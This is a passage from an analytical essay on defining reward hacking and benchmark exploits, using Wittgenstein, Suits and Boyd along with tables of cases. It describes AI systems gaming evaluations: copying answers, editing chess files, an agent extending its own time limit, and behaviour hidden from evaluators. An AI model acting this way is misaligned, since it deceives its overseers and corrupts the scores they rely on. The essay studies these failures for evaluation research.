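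Taking a vote among the tests avoids having to defend a ranking of them, but it makes sense only if the tests are reasonably independent, and they aren't. In the table, the outcome and endorsement tests never give opposite verdicts, probably because both usually depend on whether the solution served the designer's purpose. A vote that includes both tests therefore counts that criterion twice.

The airline case shows that the count can mislead. If Sierra confirmed that it meant to ban the result, the outcome and endorsement tests would change from unclear to fail, and the permission test would change from pass to fail. That single fact would change the count from two passes and one fail to one pass and four fails. For problem 124, a letter in which Erdős admitted miswriting the question would have a similar effect, although the proof would still pass the permission test because Aristotle proved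 the statement it was given.

### What the label is for

The most useful approach is to ask what the label is for. Someone might need it to repair a task, decide whether to trust a score, or judge how a model behaved.

| Purpose | Airline booking | Erdős problem 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the task | treat as an exploit: the policy allows what the grader rejects, so one of them has to change | treat as an exploit: the statement needs splitting into two |
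| Trusting a score | use neither label: set the original score aside | legitimate for the 1997 question, no credit for the 1996 conjecture |
| Judging conduct | mostly legitimate: the model followed the wording and complied once the intent was explicit | legitimate: Aristotle proved what it was given |

The bug and patch tests are most helpful for repairing a task, because they identify what to change. The outcome and blind-spot tests matter most for judging scores, and the permission test matters most for judging conduct. Someone repairing a task can reasonably call a solution an exploit on weak evidence, since a clearer policy does little harm even if the old solution was acceptable. Accusing a model of misconduct should require stronger evidence.

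The choice can affect how models compare. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also covered other faults in the tasks and the grading, so the loopholes account for only an unknown part of the difference. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models or measure how well they follow policies.

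Judging by purpose also has drawbacks. The same solution can be an exploit in one report and legitimate in another, so a label is little use to readers unless the report also states its purpose. Evaluators can also pick a convenient purpose after they have seen the solution. Anthropic's launch post, which advertised the model, praised the upgrade as help for a customer, while the system card treated it as a question of following instructions. Both views are defensible, but someone who read only the post would get a rather different impression of the model from someone who read only the system card.

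Some reviewers don't limit themselves to two labels. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website that tracks open mathematical problems, labels a solution a "technicality" if it formally addresses the statement but not the intended problem. This label would suit problem 124 fairly well if Erdős intended the 1996 conjecture, but less well if he wanted an answer to both questions.

Another option is to choose between the readings before any system makes an attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems. Where a problem had several possible versions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. A proof counts only if its statement is identical to the chosen one, so a system can't earn credit by proving an easier variant.

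Giving each problem a single official statement prevents arguments like the one over problem 124, but it can also exclude worthwhile results. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss problem 741, where the answer to one part depends on the meaning of "density". An earlier AI system had disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim remained open under a third. A benchmark with a single official statement would have recorded at most one of those results.

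People also have to notice that there is a choice before they can make it in advance. Bloom could compare versions that mathematicians had already written down. But whoever wrote Sierra's airline policy may not have considered the difference between banning an operation and banning a result until a model upgraded a ticket in order to change it.

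## One definition or a cluster of tests

If a single condition picked out every exploit and nothing else, evaluators could drop the other tests and stop worrying about conflicts between them. None of the six tests provides such a condition. Failing a given test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an exploit, because some exploits pass it and some legitimate strategies fail it.

| Test | An exploit that passes it | A legitimate solution that fails it |
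|---|---|---|
| Bug | the simulated hand that hovered in front of the object | Thompson's tone detector, if the chip maker's intentions count |
| Patch | the customer service model that withheld the rating link, which would work on real customers too | the search program that relied on a guarantee of alphabetical order |
| Outcome | o3's copied answers, which were the right records | an honest but mediocre program that passes SpecBench's visible tests and fails the hidden ones |
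| Blind-spot | the Pokémon agent that stayed near moving flowers | the assistant whose installation failed without leaving a trace in the log |
| Permission | the robot arm that flipped the brick | a deliberate foul in hockey |
| Endorsement | box surfing, on one reading | the upgraded airline ticket, if Sierra's designers would reject it |

The hockey example comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), he points out that a player who seeks an advantage by breaking a rule that carries a fixed penalty is still playing the game, and may be playing it well.

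The last row is the weakest. Baker's team reported box surfing as both a strategy and a flaw, so it may be an exploit that its designers accepted. But Dharna and colleagues write that the designers wanted strategies that did not rely on flaws in the physics engine. Nobody seems to have asked Sierra about the airline ticket. The endorsement test is hard to refute because a counterexample requires designers to be wrong about their own task.

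Combining the six tests doesn't help tell exploits from legitimate strategies. If failing any one test made a solution an exploit, everything in the right-hand column would be an exploit. If a solution had to fail all six to be an exploit, everything in the middle column would be legitimate.

### Success through a gap

A better candidate refers to the cause of the success: an exploit succeeds by way of a gap between what the task was for and how the designers implemented it. This is close to how Hamin and Edelman define cheating on an evaluation. As a causal claim, it has three parts:

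1. The implementation gives credit for something that doesn't serve the task's purpose.
2. The solution earned its credit because of that gap, and would not have earned it if somebody had closed the gap.
3. The system arrived at the solution because the gap made it pay.

The third part excludes accidents. Suppose a customer service model accidentally omits the rating link in 2 of 100 conversations with friendly customers and 2 of 100 with angry ones. The two missing bad ratings raise its average, but only because the company counts just the ratings it receives. The first two parts therefore hold, even though the omissions were accidental. If the model instead omits the link in 40 of 100 conversations with angry customers, accidents at the same rate would explain only about 2 of those omissions, and the gap in the company's scoring could explain the other 38.

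Popov's robot arm presumably flipped its first brick by chance, and training then made flipping more common because it earned a reward. It is slightly odd that the definition counts the first flip as luck and the later ones as exploits, even if they looked identical on video. That seems acceptable in principle, but it is another reason why a single run often isn't enough for a verdict. Someone who only wants a valid score can ignore the definition's third part, because a lucky success distorts a score as much as a learned one.

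The definition also has to handle surprises that designers welcome. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that is supposed to move forward as fast as possible. Normally the trial ends when its torso drops too low, but Batra's team removed that cut-off to see what a search for varied ways of moving would find. They sorted the results by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that zero for both feet was impossible. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

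Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit, and it would be one for somebody who wanted a walking robot. But Batra's team wanted to find unusual movements, and the robot produced one. The result contradicted their expectations but didn't defeat their purpose, so it doesn't meet the first part of the definition. Krenn's tenth dimension doesn't meet it either, for the same reason.

The fusion reactor case is harder to classify because somebody has to decide whether protecting the machine was part of the task or only a condition for using the result before the definition can be applied.

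The definition explains why the six tests are useful. The bug, blind-spot and permission tests check for gaps in the environment, the evaluator and the rules, respectively. The patch test checks whether success depended on the gap, and the outcome and endorsement tests help show whether the solution served the purpose. The formal notion of a hackable pair of rewards covers only the first part of the definition.

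The definition leaves out how to find the purpose. People can intend to exclude something they haven't thought of, so flipping bricks can go against what Popov's team intended even though nobody had thought of it. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a good example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person says that they didn't mean that sort of game. This can be true even if they hadn't thought of dice beforehand. Everyone understands what the person in this example wanted, but people disagree about what was wanted in the cases of the airline policy and Erdős problem 124.

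### Family resemblance

The dice example comes from a discussion of whether a word needs a definition. Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common, and tells the reader to look instead of assuming they must share something. Many games have winners and losers, but patience has no competing players, and a child throwing a ball at a wall isn't trying to win. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most of the other features.

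Wittgenstein concludes that games are related by "family resemblances", much as members of a family may share a build, a walk or an eye colour without all sharing any one of them. He compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even though none runs its whole length.

Exploits seem to share overlapping similarities rather than one feature that sets them all apart. The flipped brick depended on a coding error and produced no stack. The hovering hand also failed at its task, but it relied on the evaluators being unable to see the failure. o3's copied answers also depended on what the grader couldn't see, but they were correct. The brick and the copied answers each resemble the hand but have little in common with each other. Both would stop working if somebody removed the feature they relied on, but so would many legitimate strategies.

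A cluster concept is a more orderly version of the same idea. The word applies when enough features from a list are present, and no particular feature is required. This explains how researchers could extend "reward hacking" from robot arms to language models without redefining it, and why lists of examples have been so useful for teaching the term. Wittgenstein suggests explaining "game" the same way, by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are called games.

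One worry about a cluster of tests is that nothing fixes how many failed tests make a case an exploit, so an evaluator who already knows the cases can pick the threshold that gives the preferred answer. Among the nine disputed cases compared earlier, the radio, the Tetris program, the grasping hand and the crashed server count as exploits if the threshold is three clear failures. Lowering it to two adds box surfing and the edited chess file, and raising it to four removes the Tetris program.

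Wittgenstein would probably not be troubled by the lack of a single definition. People could measure in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres, and he says we can draw a boundary "for a special purpose". That is a good defence of using the everyday word without a definition. But publishing a cheating rate is a special purpose that requires a boundary, and family resemblance doesn't help in choosing where to draw it.

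### Suits's definition of a game

Suits thought games could be defined after all. He said that playing a game means trying to bring about a particular state of affairs using only the means the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and players accept the rules only because they make the activity possible. His short version is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

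If he is right, the common element in games is the players' attitude to the rules, and Wittgenstein's readers could miss it because comparing cards with balls can't reveal it. Like that attitude, the gap between purpose and implementation is a relation, so people comparing videos of exploits could miss it too.

Suits's account also helps with solutions that get the right result by the wrong means. A runner who cuts across the infield can cross the finish line first but hasn't won the race. Suits distinguishes crossing the line, which anyone can describe without mentioning a game, from winning, which requires following the rules. The same distinction applies to the models that edited Palisade's chess files.

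He imagines two travellers, Smith and Jones, going from A to C. The quickest route is through B, but there is a rule against it. Smith wants to hear a concert at C, so he would like to abolish the rule. Jones is in a race to reach C without going through B, so abolishing the rule would defeat the purpose of his journey. When the CSS chess engine used a Python library, a user who just wanted a working engine would have been like Smith, while the researchers were like Jones. This explains why the same shortcut can be helpful at work and cheating in an evaluation, where the restrictions often make the result informative.

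It is less clear that Suits has refuted Wittgenstein. Ring-a-ring-a-roses has no obvious goal that its rules make harder to reach, so Suits's definition seems to exclude it. A defender can say that it isn't really a game, but then the definition is arguably changing what counts as a game instead of describing it. The causal definition of an exploit has the same problem if its defenders cite the definition itself as the reason for calling the reactor controller an exploit. Suits's and Wittgenstein's approaches don't always conflict. Huang and Ryall, in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing*, apply both to whether philosophy is a kind of game, and find that both support a close relationship between philosophy and games.

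### Features with a common cause

Family resemblance alone doesn't predict which features will occur together, but a version by the philosopher Richard Boyd does. It is part of his account of natural kinds, which are categories, such as biological species, that are supposed to reflect real divisions in the world. He argued that members of a kind tend to share a cluster of properties because some mechanism produces them together.

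Diseases are a simple example. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* argues that the underlying disease process explains why certain symptoms, responses to treatment and prognoses tend to occur together. A patient can lack a typical symptom and still have the disease.

The common cause of exploits might be strong optimisation, which Dharna and colleagues say can potentially exploit every available degree of freedom. If so, different training methods should produce similar exploits, and closing one gap should often lead to the discovery of another.

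There is some evidence for both predictions. In 1994, Karl Sims described simulated creatures that had evolved under a reward for horizontal speed. Some became tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over, and reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes. Wilke's team tried to stop computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant in isolation and discarding it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs.

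But these cases come from collections of surprising results, so they can't show how often strong optimisation does not exploit a gap. Some CheatBench results also count against a single general tendency. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, cheated often overall but never in the board games.

The larger problem is that strong optimisation also produced Move 37, so it can't be what separates exploits from legitimate strategies, though it may explain why AI systems find surprising solutions. The common cause of exploits has to be optimisation together with a gap, which brings back the causal definition. The six tests fit fairly well with that definition if they detect symptoms and it describes their cause. As in medicine, no single symptom would then be necessary or sufficient to identify an exploit.

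The analogy is limited because a disease process doesn't depend on what anyone wanted, while a gap exists only relative to a purpose. Even in biology, Boyd's account has trouble with purposes. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, report Carl Craver's argument that kinds defined by mechanisms depend partly on people's interests, because someone has to decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type and where each one ends.

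A gap in what the grader measures tends to produce a failure that the grader doesn't detect, as with the hovering hand. A gap in access controls can produce correct answers by forbidden means, as with o3. These could count as one mechanism, because both involve a gap, or as two, because they produce different symptoms and need different repairs.

### Counting the mechanisms apart

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write that "reward hacking" covers distinct mechanisms, which "should not be pooled into one rate". The table lists their four mechanisms, with an example of each from other work and a likely fix.

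| Mechanism | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a learned reward | a language model that ended every story with a wedding party | improve the reward model |
| Exploiting visible tests | the "compiler" that was a table of memorised inputs | add hidden tests |
| Manipulating the software that runs the task | a research agent that raised its own time limit from two hours to four | put the limit out of the agent's reach |
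| Neglecting quality that nobody measures | medical answers that became more complete but less accurate | score accuracy as well |

The wedding parties came from a model that a team at OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard on a measure of positive sentiment. According to Dharna and colleagues, the model steered towards a wedding whatever the prompt, and at least once it broke off a story to start an unrelated one about a wedding party. The research agent was The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate machine-learning research. It edited its code after an experiment ran out of time.

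Suppose two models each use an exploit in 10 of 100 runs, one always by memorising visible tests and the other always by changing its time limit. A pooled rate makes them look the same, but adding hidden tests would stop only the first model's exploit. Pooled rates also depend on the mix of tasks, so a benchmark with more tasks that have visible tests would make the first model look worse even if its behaviour didn't change.

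Ulurmak and Kurban are also cautious about causes. They discuss Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a well-known division of its effects into four types. They insist that assigning a failure to one of these types requires evidence of how it happened, not just its symptoms. This is sensible, but such evidence can take a long time to gather, as Thompson and Layzell found when they spent months on a single circuit.

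Counting categories separately also requires boundaries between them. Dharna and colleagues say the boundary between reward flaws and environment flaws is fuzzy because rewards and environments jointly define a task. In their analysis, the Pokémon agent's fixation on flowers and water required a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations, and an agent that saw individual pixels. Changing any one of these could have prevented it. Finer categories are also harder to apply consistently, as the *hacktrace* annotator's lower agreement on types of shortcut showed.

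A list of mechanisms also doesn't provide a rule for deciding what belongs on it. In the PAIRED training method, one program creates challenges that are supposed to be hard for a learner but manageable for its partner. The program's reward is the partner's score minus the learner's. When researchers tried this with simulated robots, the program appeared to tell the two apart and applied stronger forces to the learner while making things easier for the partner. The difference in scores grew, but the training didn't work.

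None of the four categories fits this case well, but the causal definition covers it because the reward was for a difference in scores but was meant to find useful challenges. So it makes sense to use the definition to decide whether a case is an exploit, and the mechanisms to decide how to count and repair it. Fuzzy boundaries do less harm if a case can have more than one label. The Pokémon agent could count under reward, environment and observation, as long as nobody reports the sum of the three counts as the number of exploits.
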